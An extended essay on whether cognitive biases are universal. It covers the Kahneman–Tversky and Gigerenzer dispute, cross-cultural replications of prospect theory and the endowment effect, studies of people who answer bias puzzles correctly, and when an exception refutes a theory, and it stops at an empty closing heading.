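In 1996 Kahneman and Tversky published a blunt reply to Gigerenzer, complaining mainly that he had refuted a view they did not hold. They had never claimed that heuristics operate regardless of how a problem is worded, or that people get every problem of a given type wrong. Their work on framing was about the effects of wording, and they had themselves reported in 1983 that people make fewer errors when a problem is stated in counts. They also pointed out that only two of the twelve biases in their 1974 review concerned the probability of single events. Anchoring, one of the others, distorts estimates of numbers that anyone can look up.

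They did claim that judgements of frequency have biases too, and they tested this with the Linda problem. They asked Stanford students to imagine 1,000 women who fit her description and estimate how many were bank tellers and how many were both bank tellers and active feminists. Of the 36 students who answered both questions, 64% estimated no more feminist bank tellers than bank tellers. But when separate groups answered, the typical estimate was "13–20" for bank tellers and "more than 50" for feminist bank tellers. Asking for counts helped only people who could compare the two groups of women.

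This result favours Kahneman and Tversky's explanation that counts help by making it easy to see that one group lies inside another. If counts helped because the mind handles frequencies correctly, as Gigerenzer thought, they should have helped in both conditions.

Collins's blog post *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky* quotes Gigerenzer's response that no student in the separate groups had been inconsistent, since none had answered both questions. That is true, and it matters if we want to know which individuals are biased. But as Kahneman and Tversky said, a drug trial can show that one drug works better than another even if no patient has taken both.

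The evidence on other biases is similar. Gigerenzer repeated the engineers-and-lawyers experiment, letting people draw the descriptions from an urn so they could see that the sampling was random, and reported that base-rate neglect largely disappeared. Kahneman and Tversky examined his figures and found that the answers to all six informative descriptions were still off by 6.6 to 15.5 percentage points, in the direction they had predicted.

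For overconfidence, they cited a study in which students answered questions about psychology. The students got 72% right, and their average confidence in each answer was 81%. But when asked what share they had got right overall, they estimated 63%. Asking for a total turned nine points of overconfidence into nine points of underconfidence, so the students were still inaccurate.

Kahneman and Tversky said they would have agreed with Gigerenzer if he had claimed only that *some* cognitive illusions are *sometimes* reduced when people judge frequencies. That claim is a fair summary of the experiments above.

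### Can an experiment show that people are irrational?

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen had made a more radical objection in 1981, arguing that no experiment could show that ordinary people are fundamentally irrational.

Cohen begins by asking how we know that a rule of reasoning is correct. He thought that in the end we can only test it against people's considered judgements about particular cases, and that these must include the judgements of ordinary people. But those same judgements are the evidence for people's underlying ability to reason, much as native speakers' sense of what sounds right is the evidence for the grammar they know. If the norm and the ability both come from the same judgements, they can't conflict. So when people give a wrong answer in an experiment, the cause must be something other than a faulty ability to reason. Perhaps they slipped, the question misled them,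 nobody had taught them the relevant mathematics, or the experimenter is using the wrong norm.

One weakness is that people can think something over and still be wrong. Stich and the psychologist Richard Nisbett had already pointed out in 1980 that some people accept the gambler's fallacy even on reflection, but that does not make it good reasoning.

Cohen's conclusion also matters less for universality than it might seem, because a predictable error is a bias in the psychologists' sense whether or not it reflects a flaw in people's underlying ability. People who speak perfect English still make slips, and if most of them made the same slip in the same place, we would want to know why. Tversky and Kahneman used a test that Cohen might have liked. They called an answer a fallacy only if most of the people who gave it would agree, once someone had explained it, that they had made a real error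 and should have known better. The doctors who were dismayed by their own answers accepted the norm they had broken, so those answers meet the test.

### Are the two camps compatible?

Samuels and colleagues think most of the dispute is an illusion. They say each side's experiments support its core claim but not its more sweeping one. Kahneman and Tversky's core claim is that many of our judgements about probability are wrong because we rely on heuristics. Gigerenzer and his allies' is that many others are right because we reason well about some kinds of problem, such as those stated in counts. Both can be true. The conflict comes from sweeping statements like Gigerenzer's "we need not necessarily worry about human rationality" and, on the other side, one writer's description of humans as uniformly "probability-blind".

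The best argument that the errors are real is that Gigerenzer's own claims depend on it. He says that people reason better when they are given counts instead of probabilities, and he has taught doctors to use counts. But a doctor's answers can only improve if there was something wrong with them before, and he measures improvement by agreement with Bayes' rule, the norm that Kahneman and Tversky used.

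Gigerenzer still rejects the three philosophers' attempt to settle the dispute. In 2024 he wrote that they had treated it as a question of how rational people are, when it was really about what rationality is. He thinks the rules of probability and expected value are binding only in what the statistician Leonard Savage called small worlds, such as roulette, where we know every possible outcome. In a large world, such as launching a new product or planning a war, nobody can list the outcomes, and a simple heuristic may do better than a calculation. On this view, we should judge a way of thinking by how well it works in its surroundings. He adds that he and two colleagues searched more than a thousand articles on supposed biases and found no evidence that breaking these rules makes people poorer or less healthy, although he has said elsewhere that a lack of evidence of harm is not evidence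 that there is none.

I think Samuels, Stich and Bishop are right about Linda and the medical test. The conjunction rule doesn't depend on living in a small world, because a feminist bank teller is a bank teller however uncertain everything else is. A doctor who tells a healthy woman that she almost certainly has cancer has made a mistake on anyone's account. Gigerenzer's complaint has more force for coin strings, framing and loss aversion, where reasonable people disagree about the right answer. Even if everyone on earth gave the same answer in those cases, we would have to decide whether it was an error before calling it a universal bias.

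## Do the biases appear in every country and culture?

Kahneman and Tversky could not settle whether people everywhere show the same biases, because they mostly tested students and professionals in Israel and North America. To be universal, the biases would also have to appear in Peruvian shopkeepers, Tanzanian foragers and adults who have never been to school.

### Degrees of universality

In 2005 the psychologists Ara Norenzayan and Steven Heine distinguished four levels of universality for mental processes.

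- A *nonuniversal* is missing from some cultures. People who learn arithmetic on an abacus tend to picture its beads when they calculate in their heads. On an East Asian abacus some beads stand for five, so these people often miss by exactly five, a mistake that others rarely make.
- An *existential universal* exists in every culture, but people don't use it for the same purposes. Success and failure affect motivation everywhere, for example, but in experiments North American students worked longer at a task after doing well on a similar one, and Japanese students worked longer after doing badly.
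- A *functional universal* serves the same purpose everywhere but is stronger in some places. In every society that researchers have tested, some people will pay to punish a stranger for being unfair, but in some societies far more people do so.
- An *accessibility universal* serves the same purpose everywhere and is about equally strong. An audience makes people better at easy tasks and worse at hard ones, and something similar happens even to cockroaches.

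The population claim holds for a bias if it is a functional or an accessibility universal. If the bias is only an existential universal, the capacity claim still holds because people everywhere have the underlying heuristic, but in some places the heuristic may not lead to the error.

### Why Western samples are not enough

Most of psychology's evidence comes from the United States. *Global minds and local contexts* (Jia, 2026) cites a 2008 review of six leading journals, which found that 68% of their samples were American. When other researchers checked the same journals more than ten years later, the share was 67%.

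Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2009), in *The Weirdest People in the World*, objected to broad claims about human psychology based on samples like these. They called the societies sampled WEIRD, for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. They argued that people from such societies are often unusual compared with the rest of the world, and American students especially so.

Repeating an experiment at another American or Swedish university does little to test whether a bias appears in every population. Students in both countries have spent years answering written questions with a single right answer, and they have handled money since childhood. If either experience produces a bias, the bias will turn up in both countries and look like human nature.

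### Choices between gambles in 19 countries

In 1979 Kahneman and Tversky published prospect theory, their account of how people choose between risky options. They asked people to choose between 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain and an 80% chance of 4,000, and 80% took the certain sum. When the choice was between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000, 65% chose the chance of 4,000.

Either choice is reasonable alone, but together they break expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. Someone who prefers the certain sum must value the two amounts so that

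u(3,000) > 0.8 × u(4,000),

where u is how much the money is worth to her. Dividing both sides by four gives

0.25 × u(3,000) > 0.2 × u(4,000),

so she should prefer the 25% chance as well. Kahneman and Tversky called this pattern the certainty effect, because people give extra weight to an outcome that is sure to happen.

For *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (2020), a team led by the psychologist Kai Ruggeri put 17 of the 20 original questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages, updating the sums of money. In 1979, people had shown a clear preference on 16 of those 17 questions. When the team pooled the answers from all the countries, people showed the same preference on 15 of the 16 (94%). The certainty effect in the two questions above appeared in all 19 countries, and its strength did not vary reliably from country to country.

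The team also checked each question in each country separately, and found the original result in 247 of 304 cases (81%). Most effects were smaller than in 1979. The replication rate ranged from 69% to 94% across countries and from 15% to 100% across questions, so it varied more by question than by country.

The weakest finding was the reflection effect, in which people who play safe with gains gamble to avoid losses. It appeared in 73% of the combinations of question and country. The other five effects the team tested, including framing, appeared everywhere.

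This is good evidence, but it comes from a fairly narrow set of people. Fourteen of the 19 countries were European, and none was in Africa or South Asia. Two thirds of the participants had been to university.

### Ten biases in 27 countries

*The persistence of cognitive biases in financial decisions across economic groups* (Ruggeri, Ashcroft-Jones and colleagues, 2023) reports a study of 4,958 people in 27 countries, including Pakistan, Oman and Peru. Participants answered 15 short, two-option questions designed to reveal ten biases. The researchers compared people who had escaped poverty with people who hadn't and found no difference in how biased they were.

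In the analysis of all ten biases, which covered 3,346 people, rates ranged from 28.2% for temporal discounting (choosing a smaller sum now over a larger one later) to 70% for the ambiguity effect (avoiding an option because its odds are unknown). The average participant showed 3.23 biases, but that figure probably leaves out some of the ten. Another bias had a rate of about 50%, so if the rest fell between 28.2% and 70%, the average across all ten would be at least 3.4.

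The rates are hard to interpret. One question offered a choice between a lottery with one winning ticket in 10 and a lottery with 10 winning tickets in 100. The chances are equal, so someone who doesn't care and picks at random will look biased half the time. About half the participants chose the "biased" option, and Ruggeri and colleagues concede that this question may not be useful. In the Linda problem, by contrast, one answer is wrong, so even a 28% error rate would be a lot of errors.

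The researchers found no significant differences between countries in the overall chance of showing a bias, but the rates of particular biases did differ. Their regression for people who grew up poor implies that, among those still on low incomes, about 27% of Americans and 66% of Turks showed temporal discounting. Prices were rising very fast in Turkey, and taking money now rather than later is sensible if it will soon buy less, so some of the Turkish answers may not have been errors.

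The same regression implies a loss aversion rate of about 64% in the United States and 4% in Greece. A gap that large seems more likely to come from a problem with the Greek version of the question than from a real difference between the two countries.

### Biases that people learn from experience

Most cross-cultural studies ask people to read about their options, so the results depend on language and schooling. In *Outcome context-dependence is not WEIRD* (2023), Anlló, Bavard and colleagues instead had 561 people learn by trial and error in 11 countries, including India, Iran, Morocco, Japan and the United States.

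Participants repeatedly chose between two symbols. In some pairs, one symbol gave 1 point 75% of the time and the other gave 1 point 25% of the time. In other pairs, the odds were the same but the prize was 10 points. Participants learned which symbol in each pair was better. The researchers then had them choose between the better symbol from a 1-point pair, worth 0.75 points on average, and the worse symbol from a 10-point pair, worth 2.5.

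People picked the more valuable symbol only 33% of the time, and the rate was below 50% in every country. They seem to have remembered how each symbol compared with the one it was first paired with, instead of what it paid. When the researchers wrote out the same odds and prizes, most people chose correctly, though their willingness to take risks differed clearly between countries.

The study had about 51 people per country, which is too few to show that the learning bias is equally strong everywhere. But the bias was in the same direction in all 11 countries, as the claim about populations requires.

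### Overconfidence in Canada, Hong Kong and Japan

Overconfidence seems to vary more. *Overconfidence is universal?* (Muthukrishna, Henrich and colleagues, 2018) examines one form, overplacement, which means ranking yourself higher among other people than you really are. The 319 participants were students in Japan and Hong Kong, and Canadian students of European or East Asian descent.

Each student took a maths test and a test of reading emotions from photographs of eyes. Before and after each test, they spread ten coins or tokens across ten bands, from the bottom tenth of students to the top tenth, to show where they expected to rank. Some could keep the coins they had placed in the correct band. The researchers subtracted each student's actual rank from the predicted one.

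Before the emotions test, with no money at stake, European Canadians overrated their rank by about 10 percentile points, East Asian Canadians by 11 and Hong Kong students by 6. Japanese students underrated theirs by about 3, a gap not reliably different from zero.

But Japanese students who could win money for accuracy placed themselves about 11 points higher, relative to their real rank, than those who could not. European Canadians rated themselves more modestly on the maths test than on the other test, and more modestly after taking either test than before it. Added together, these two effects suggest that they slightly underrated themselves after the maths test. So whether Canadians are overconfident and Japanese people are not depends on the task and the stakes.

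These results concern rank and provide little evidence about calibration. Muthukrishna and colleagues measured how tightly students bunched their coins, but could not determine how tightly the students should have bunched them.

### The endowment effect among the Hadza

The endowment effect is the tendency to value something more because you own it. In a classic experiment, researchers gave some people a mug and others a chocolate bar, and about 90% of each group declined to swap. Psychologists usually explain this by loss aversion, since giving up something you own feels like a loss.

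Apicella, Azevedo and colleagues (2014), in *Evolutionary Origins of the Endowment Effect*, tested 91 adults among the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in northern Tanzania. Some Hadza camps are near a village that tourists visit, where people sell bows and buy food. Others are so remote that tour companies seldom reach them. Each person received one of two packets of biscuits and could trade it for the other, then did the same with two lighters.

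If ownership makes no difference, people should trade half the time, whichever item is more popular. Suppose 70% of people prefer packet A to packet B. Half the people get A, and 30% of them will want to swap. The other half get B, and 70% of them will want to swap, so the average is 50%.

People in the remote camps traded 53% of the time, compared with 25% in the camps near tourists. The remote group showed no sign of the effect, though the sample was small enough that a true trading rate of 43% would also fit the data.

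Apicella and colleagues thought it unlikely that people attached to their possessions had moved closer to the village, because only 3.8% of social ties linked the camps near tourists with those on the far side of the lake. Handling the item before choosing did not explain the difference, which remained when the experimenter left both items on the ground, tossed a coin to decide which one the person owned, and handed nothing over until the person had chosen.

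If the result holds, it refutes the population claim for the endowment effect, since one population without the bias is enough. It does not refute the capacity claim, because the Hadza near the village come from the same people, and tourists had been coming in large numbers for only about five years.

The study cannot show what made the difference, because those Hadza had met markets, new goods and Westerners all at once. Ownership also works differently in the remote camps, where people share almost all their food and someone with two knives will soon face demands for one. Even the capuchin monkeys that seemed to dislike losses had first learned to trade tokens with humans, so trading experience may matter for them too.

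The result also doesn't show that isolated Hadza lack loss aversion in general, because the endowment effect may have other causes, such as a fear of trading at a bad price. That fear would make little sense to people who don't use prices.

### Does culture change what people see?

Kahneman compared biases to visual illusions, but illusions themselves may depend on culture. The usual example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which a line with fins opening outwards looks longer than an equal line with arrowheads pointing outwards. In the 1960s Marshall Segall, Donald Campbell and Melville Herskovits measured the illusion's strength in more than a dozen societies. American students saw the two lines as equal only when the arrowhead line was about a fifth longer, while San foragers in southern Africa were almost unaffected.

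Segall's team suggested that people who grow up among square rooms and straight edges learn to see the fins as corners, and so as clues to distance. Henrich and colleagues used the study as one of their main examples of how unusual Western minds might be.

In 2025 the psychologists Dorsa Amir and Chaz Firestone challenged this account. They pointed out that various animals experience the illusion, that people can feel a version of it by touch, and that blind children in India saw it soon after surgery gave them sight. None of them could have learned it by looking at carpentered rooms. As Jia notes, Amir and Firestone also found inconsistencies in the original cross-cultural evidence.

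The evidence from animals and newly sighted children is strong evidence that the illusion does not depend on Western surroundings. Its strength may still vary between cultures, since experience could adjust an inborn tendency. But the case for large cultural differences relied on the old measurements, which are now in doubt, so the illusion is no longer a good example of something peculiar to the West.

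### Could the tests have missed cultural differences?

Many Labs 2, a project published in 2018, repeated 28 psychology experiments with 15,305 people in 36 countries. About half reproduced the original result. Only three of the 28 effects differed reliably between more and less WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) countries. Other researchers have cited this finding as evidence that culture matters little.

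In *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity*, Schimmelpfennig, Spicer and colleagues (2024) argue that the project was poorly suited to detecting cultural differences. Its participants came from universities and an online work platform, and 39% of them were in the United States. Samples like these leave out the more than 700 million adults who have never been to school. The project also treated everyone tested in a country as belonging to that country's culture, and it sorted countries into two groups that put Chile with Germany and Sweden but not with Uruguay.

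Simulations by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues indicated that the project had little chance of detecting cultural differences. When they reanalysed its data with better measures of culture, the differences grew slightly but the conclusion stayed much the same. Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan are among the project's critics and are partly defending their own thesis, but anyone can check who took part in it.

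The same criticism applies to the studies of biases. In about half the countries in the ten-bias regression, fewer than 50 people took part. If 60% of people in one country and 40% in another really have a bias, a comparison of 50 people from each would miss the difference about half the time.

Finding a bias in every country studied also does not rule out exceptions. If 15% of the world's populations lacked the certainty effect, a random sample of 19 would include none of them about 5% of the time. The 19 countries in the 2020 study were not chosen at random, and their participants were mostly young and educated, so the study could easily have missed some exceptions.

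The certainty effect, framing and the learning bias have broad support because they appeared in every country tested, including some with very different histories. The endowment effect, overplacement and temporal discounting vary considerably. The international evidence for loss aversion and base-rate neglect depends heavily on a few short questions. Anchoring replicated well in an earlier Many Labs project, but most of that project's samples were American.

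None of the multi-country studies described here used the Linda problem or tested the truth effect. The Linda problem would be hard to use in other cultures because it works only if readers recognise the stereotype. Someone with no image of a feminist or a bank teller might give the right answer for that reason alone, so researchers would need to write a new description for each culture and check that people there found it typical.

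## What would an immune person be like, and would one refute the theory?

Comparisons between countries use averages, and the average in every country can show the predicted bias even if some people in each country don't. Those people would be immune if their judgements stayed free of the bias. Researchers can't observe that directly because they see only people's answers, and people can reach a right answer in at least five ways.

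- **No pull.** The wrong answer never attracts the person.
- **Correction.** The wrong answer comes to mind, but the person rejects it.
- **Recognition.** The person has met the puzzle before and remembers the trick.
- **Opposite leaning.** The person is biased the other way, and the test only catches people who are biased in the usual direction.
- **Luck.** The person guessed well.

These people would all answer the Linda problem correctly, but their results would differ on a new problem of the same kind. A student who recognised Linda from a psychology lecture might still rate an earthquake that causes a flood as more probable than a flood. Someone who isn't drawn to the wrong answer should get both right, and so should someone who is drawn to it but reliably corrects herself, at least when she has time to think. Only the last two are immune in a sense that matters.

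### Right at once, or right on second thoughts

The psychologist Wim De Neys and his colleagues ask people for two answers to each problem, to try to separate those who feel no pull toward the biased answer from those who feel it and correct themselves. People must give the first answer quickly while doing another task, which leaves little chance to deliberate. They then see the problem again and can take as long as they like.

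In *Do we de-bias ourselves?*, Raoelison and De Neys (2019) used this procedure with 62 people and 50 disguised versions of the bat-and-ball problem. In one, a building has 340 dogs and cats in total, and there are 300 more dogs than cats. How many cats are there? The tempting answer is 40, but the correct answer is 20. People had five seconds to choose from four options while remembering where four crosses had appeared in a grid.

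Most people (38 of the 62) gave the tempting answer both times, from the first problem to the last. Another 10 began that way but worked out the solution within the first 20 problems and mostly answered correctly afterwards. The remaining 14 gave the right final answer to the very first problem and rarely went wrong after that.

Only 5 of those 14 were also right on their first, hurried answer from the beginning, and with four options, one or two of them may have guessed correctly by luck. The other 19 people who ended up answering correctly all started with a wrong hunch. But once they had corrected themselves, usually only once or twice, their hurried answers were right too. So a person can go from correcting the error to no longer making it in a few minutes, at least for one kind of problem.

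Other studies by the group suggest that right first answers are common among people who do well. The Psychologist reported that in early experiments by Bence Bago and De Neys, people gave the logical answer straight away about 30% of the time, and switched to it after thinking only about 10% of the time. In *The smart intuitor*, Raoelison, Thompson and De Neys found that scores on tests of cognitive capacity correlated at 0.44 with getting the first answer right, but only 0.22 with correcting a wrong one. Squaring these correlations shows that the scores account for about 19% of the differences between people in getting the first answer right and 5% in correcting a wrong one.

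The same procedure works for errors that involve no arithmetic. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people say two, although Noah built the Ark. On the usual account, anyone who avoids this error must first think "two" and then catch the mistake. *Moses illusions, fast and slow* (Beucler, 2025) argues from three experiments that this account needs revising.

Kahneman's account suggests that an immune person would be vigilant, constantly overruling tempting thoughts. Such a person would be vulnerable when tired or rushed, or when nothing in the problem prompted a check. De Neys's results suggest instead that the right answer would seem obvious to an immune person, and that kind of immunity should hold up much better.

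### Is a fast right answer really free of the pull?

A right answer within five seconds doesn't prove that the wrong one had no appeal, because both may have come to mind and the person may have quickly chosen the right one. The bat-and-ball sum is also easy enough that some people could do it in that time, even while remembering crosses.

In 2023 Andrew Meyer and Shane Frederick, who made the bat-and-ball problem famous, published 59 studies of it with more than 73,000 participants. According to Byrd's *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later*, they were not convinced that most correct answers are intuitive. Everyone in this debate accepts that some people answer correctly without reflection, but they disagree about how many do, and how. In Byrd's own research, people thought aloud as they worked, and the share of correct answers that came without reflection ranged from about 20% to 80%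 depending on the problem, with the bat-and-ball problem at the high end.

Most people are strongly drawn to the wrong answer. When Meyer and Frederick told online participants that the answer was *not* 10 cents, nearly half still said 10 cents. Meyer told CUHK Business School, where he teaches, that first conclusions can be "very sticky" even when people reached them with very little thought.

A fast right answer might also come from a different shortcut that happens to work. *Logical intuitions or matching heuristics?* raises this possibility for judgements about whether an argument is valid. Someone might prefer valid arguments because of a surface feature they tend to share, not because she has any sense of logic. Raoelison and De Neys considered a similar explanation for their own results. A person could get every bat-and-ball problem right by halving the first number that comes to mind.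 But half the problems in the experiment were controls such as "340 dogs and cats, 300 dogs", where the obvious answer of 40 is correct and halving it is wrong. First answers to the controls were right about 97% of the time, so people who used the rule must also have noticed when to use it.

The skill may not extend to other kinds of problems. Someone who has mastered "300 more than" problems might know nothing about base rates. To show immunity to a bias rather than to one puzzle, a person would have to solve problems that test the same bias in different words.

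### Recognition, opposite leanings and luck

The classic puzzles are now so well known that it is hard to tell whether someone is immune or has seen the problem before. At the end of Raoelison and De Neys's experiment, 26 of the 62 participants said they had seen the bat-and-ball problem before, and 17 of those 26 answered it correctly. So as many as 17 of the 24 people who answered correctly from the start or learned to do so may have arrived knowing the solution. Remembering "5 cents" wouldn't help with a version about counting cats, but remembering that the obvious answer is twice the right one would. The researchers reached the same conclusions when they left these participants out.

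A person with the opposite bias is easy to mistake for an immune one. After a long run of red at roulette, a man who commits the gambler's fallacy bets on black. His friend expects the streak to continue and bets on red. The friend would pass a test for the gambler's fallacy, but both are mistaken, because past spins don't affect the next one.

Such people turn up in experiments. Rouder and Haaf reanalysed a task in which 58 people judged whether a pattern tilted left or right. On average, people were faster with slight rightward tilts. Six were probably faster with leftward ones, although the evidence was strong for only one of them. Rouder and Haaf also describe a study of the truth effect by Martin Schnuerch and colleagues, which concluded that a minority of people really do find repeated statements *less* believable than new ones. Repetition is no more a reason to doubt a statement than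 to believe it, so these people are biased too.

Luck matters most when a test is short and offers few options. Someone who answers the two-statement Linda problem by flipping a coin has a 50% chance of getting it right. People's judgements also vary from one occasion to the next. *Enriching Psychological Research by Exploring the Source and Nature of Noise* points out that accounts based on two kinds of thinking leave open whether intuition is noisy. If it is, the same person could give the tempting answer on Monday and the right one on Tuesday without having learned anything.

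Giving each person many problems rules out luck as an explanation for a near-perfect score. Participants in the bat-and-ball experiment contributed about 45 usable problems each, and a person clicking at random would get about 11 of them right.

### Missing biases in patients

Some of the most striking reports of missing biases concern people with brain damage. In 2010, Benedetto De Martino, Colin Camerer and Ralph Adolphs reported that two people with damage to both amygdalae seemed to lack loss aversion. The amygdalae are small structures, one deep in each half of the brain, that help us respond to threats.

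We can describe loss aversion with a number, λ, which is how many times more a loss weighs than an equal gain. A person accepts a coin toss that pays G on heads and costs L on tails if

G > λ × L.

Someone with a λ of 2 will risk losing $100 only if she could win at least $200, so she refuses the toss that pays $110. Someone with a λ of 1 has no loss aversion and accepts it. Someone with a λ below 1 weighs losses less than gains.

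*Deciding for Future Selves Reduces Loss Aversion*, which reviews this research, describes the two patients' loss aversion as dramatically absent. They still responded normally to the size of the rewards, so they had not simply stopped caring about money. But two patients is a very small sample, and according to the review, researchers still disagree about whether emotion plays a key role in loss aversion. One brain-scanning study found signs of loss aversion in other regions but not in the amygdala.

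Talmi, Hurlemann and colleagues (2010), in *Framing effect following bilateral amygdala lesion*, tested two other patients, whose amygdalae had degenerated because of Urbach-Wiethe disease, a rare genetic condition. They gambled more than healthy people did, but their choices still depended on whether the options were described as gains or losses. Losing the amygdala may therefore remove one bias and leave another intact, so immunity to loss aversion is not a reason to expect immunity to other biases.

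Lacking a bias is also not always an advantage. *Amygdala Lesions Reduce Anxiety-like Behavior in a Human Benzodiazepine-Sensitive Approach–Avoidance Conflict Test* describes a computer game in which players collect tokens while a predator sleeps nearby, and may lose them if it wakes. Two patients with amygdala damage spent less time in the safe corner than healthy players did and picked up tokens faster as each round went on, but they finished with about as many as everyone else. *Disentangling Hippocampal and Amygdala Contribution to Human Anxiety-Like Behavior* used a similar game with three patients and found that damage to the hippocampus, a neighbouring structure, rather than to the amygdala, changed how people responded to growing losses.

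In *Reduced loss aversion in pathological gambling and alcohol dependence*, Genauck, Quester and colleagues (2017) compared 19 pathological gamblers and 15 people dependent on alcohol with 17 healthy people, and found weaker loss aversion in the patients. Judged by expected value, a compulsive gambler who weighs losses and gains about equally (λ near 1) evaluates a fair coin toss more accurately than most people, but that doesn't mean he is better off overall.

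Autism is a different kind of case, since it is not an injury. In 2008 De Martino and colleagues reported that a small group of autistic adults were less affected than others by whether a choice was described in terms of money kept or money lost. Kinga Morsanyi and colleagues later found that autistic adolescents committed the conjunction fallacy less often than other adolescents. *Understanding responses of people with ASD in diverse reasoning tasks* analyses these experiments in detail (ASD is autism spectrum disorder). The autistic adolescents seemed to be less influenced by the description, and Morsanyi's team did not think they were better at applying the conjunction rule. This is closer to feeling no pull toward the wrong answer than to correcting for it.

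But these are differences between the averages of small groups. A group can be less biased on average without containing anyone free of the bias.

### What a single exception can refute

Suppose that a researcher finds a truly immune woman and tests her for years. What would she refute?

Whether one immune person would refute the theory depends on what it claims about everyone. The platypus, which lays eggs, refutes "All mammals give birth to live young" but not "Most mammals give birth to live young." A statement about an average is even harder to refute with one case. Rouder and Haaf give an example from the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of the ink a word is printed in and are usually slower when the word names a different colour. Suppose the slowing follows a bell curve across people, with an average of 30 milliseconds and a standard deviation of 40. Then about 23% of people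 are truly faster when the word and the ink disagree. The chance that 100 people picked at random would all be slower is less than one in a hundred billion, yet it is still true that people are slower on average.

The table shows what one confirmed case of each kind would do to the four claims about universality.

| How the person gets it right | Every-case claim | Person claim | Population claim | Capacity claim |
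|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never feels the pull | Refuted | Refuted | Unaffected | Refuted, if she lacks the heuristic |
| Feels the pull and always corrects it | Refuted | Refuted | Unaffected | Supported |
| Recognises a known puzzle | Refuted | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Leans the opposite way | Refuted | Refuted | Unaffected | In doubt |
| Gets lucky | Refuted | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected |

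The capacity claim is the hardest to judge. A woman might feel no pull towards the feminist bank teller because she doesn't judge probability by resemblance, which would make the claim false. Or she might judge by resemblance but know several feminist bank tellers, so Linda looks to her like a typical bank teller. Someone who leans the opposite way might lack the heuristic, or might have it and overcompensate.

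The population claim holds in every row, partly because it is so weak. If 900 people in a town of 1,000 were immune to anchoring and the other 100 shifted their estimates by 10 points, the town's average shift would be 1 point in the predicted direction, so the claim would still hold. It fails only if nobody is biased or if people with the opposite leaning cancel out the rest.

Kahneman and Tversky's theory does not depend on either of the two claims that an immune person would refute. They reported that about 15% of the students given the best-known version of the Linda problem answered it correctly. Their theory was that people often judge probability by resemblance, and that this leads to predictable errors. Someone who does not do this would not refute the theory, just as a teetotaller does not refute the claim that people often drink.

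### Does the conjunction fallacy exist?

In 2011 a follower of Karl Popper argued on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality, that the conjunction fallacy does not exist. For nearly any two statements picked at random, people don't think both together are more probable than one alone. Hardly anyone would say that a cure for cancer *and* a flood is likelier than a cure for cancer. The error appears, the critic argued, only with statements and descriptions chosen to produce it. The critic concluded that the experiments show only that clever people can fool others in artificial situations, and that the error has nothing to do with the logical form "A and B".

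Most people who replied accused the critic of confusing "sometimes" with "always". Nobody had claimed that people get every conjunction wrong. One commenter compared the experiments to testing whether a vitamin can be poisonous by giving animals an enormous dose. Such a test can show that the vitamin is capable of poisoning, but not how often it poisons people in ordinary life. Another argument was that researchers can't trick people into every kind of mistake. For example, it would be very hard to convince an adult that two paperclips and two more make three.

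Commenters also raised the bets on a die, where 65% of students with real money at stake chose a sequence that could never be the better bet. The critic replied that the students didn't know how to solve the problem, and that ignorance is not a bias. But if the students had merely been ignorant, their guesses should have been spread over all three sequences, instead of nearly two thirds making the same wrong choice. When asked to suggest a better experiment, the critic couldn't think of one and said that this kind of research should stop until somebody did, which made the critic's own claim impossible to test.

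The critic was right on one point, as one of the replies conceded, which is that the word "and" does not cause the error. People go wrong because they judge probability by resemblance, and the conjunction fallacy is a symptom of this. Conjunctions are useful to researchers because they make it possible to prove that an answer is wrong.

So it is no surprise that the conjunction fallacy appears only sometimes. Costello and Watts (2017) note in *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates* that people make the error at rates of 80% or more for some pairs of events and very rarely for others. The theory should be judged by whether it can predict which pairs produce the error. When Tversky and Kahneman's students ranked the statements about Linda by probability, their average order matched other students' ranking by resemblance, with "feminist bank teller" above "bank teller" but below "feminist".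 The probability ranking therefore broke the conjunction rule for "bank teller" but not for "feminist", as the theory implies.

The same thing happened with Bill, an imaginary man whom the researchers described as intelligent but unimaginative and lifeless. People thought "an accountant who plays jazz for a hobby" was more likely than "plays jazz for a hobby", but not more likely than "an accountant". In his LessWrong essay *Conjunction Fallacy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky reports that 83% of 32 graduate students with statistical training made this error. By contrast, adding a flood to a cure for cancer doesn't make it more typical of anything, so few people should get that pair wrong.

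### When is it fair to set an exception aside?

Commenters on LessWrong defended the theory by narrowing it, a move Popper called ad hoc. A theory that its defenders can narrow whenever they like is worthless. If biologists could exclude the platypus from the mammals because it lays eggs, no animal could ever disprove the claim that all mammals give birth to live young, and we would learn nothing from it.

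The biologist is wrong to exclude the platypus just because it is an exception, since it has fur and makes milk and is a mammal on every other ground. Setting an exception aside is fair if we can identify it without looking at the result we want to protect. The capacity claim is about every normal human mind, and we can fairly exclude a patient with amygdala damage because a brain scan shows the damage whether or not she is averse to losses. But it would be ad hoc to call a healthy student abnormal because she chose "bank teller".

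Even a fair exclusion means the claim covers fewer people. If researchers exclude patients, autistic people and everyone who has studied statistics, they can no longer claim that a bias is universal.

A better way to deal with an exception is to find a deeper rule that covers it. Rouder and Haaf call such exceptions reducible. In memory tests, Black people may recognise Black faces better than White ones, while White people do the opposite. One rule may explain both results, which is that people remember faces from their own group better. Similarly, some people saw the dress in a famous photograph as blue and black, while others saw it as white and gold. The difference seems to depend on whether a person assumes that the light in the photograph is natural or artificial.

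Left-handedness is their example of an irreducible exception. No deeper rule makes left-handers and right-handers the same, so a theory of throwing has to allow for both.

The woman who knows several feminist bank tellers is a reducible exception to the conjunction fallacy. She uses the same heuristic as everyone else, but her stereotypes differ. We can test this explanation by giving her a new description that fits her stereotypes and seeing whether she makes the error. If she does, the theory is better supported than before, since it has predicted something about her that we didn't know. If she doesn't, and keeps getting new problems right, the explanation has failed, and inventing another one would be making excuses for the theory.

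The people who doubt repeated statements look more like left-handers. Schnuerch and colleagues thought it unlikely that the mental processes behind the truth effect could also produce its reverse. The doubters may, for example, clearly remember seeing the statement before and suspect the experimenter's motives. A single rule covering both groups would have to be more complicated than "repetition makes statements seem true".

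### What would count against the theory

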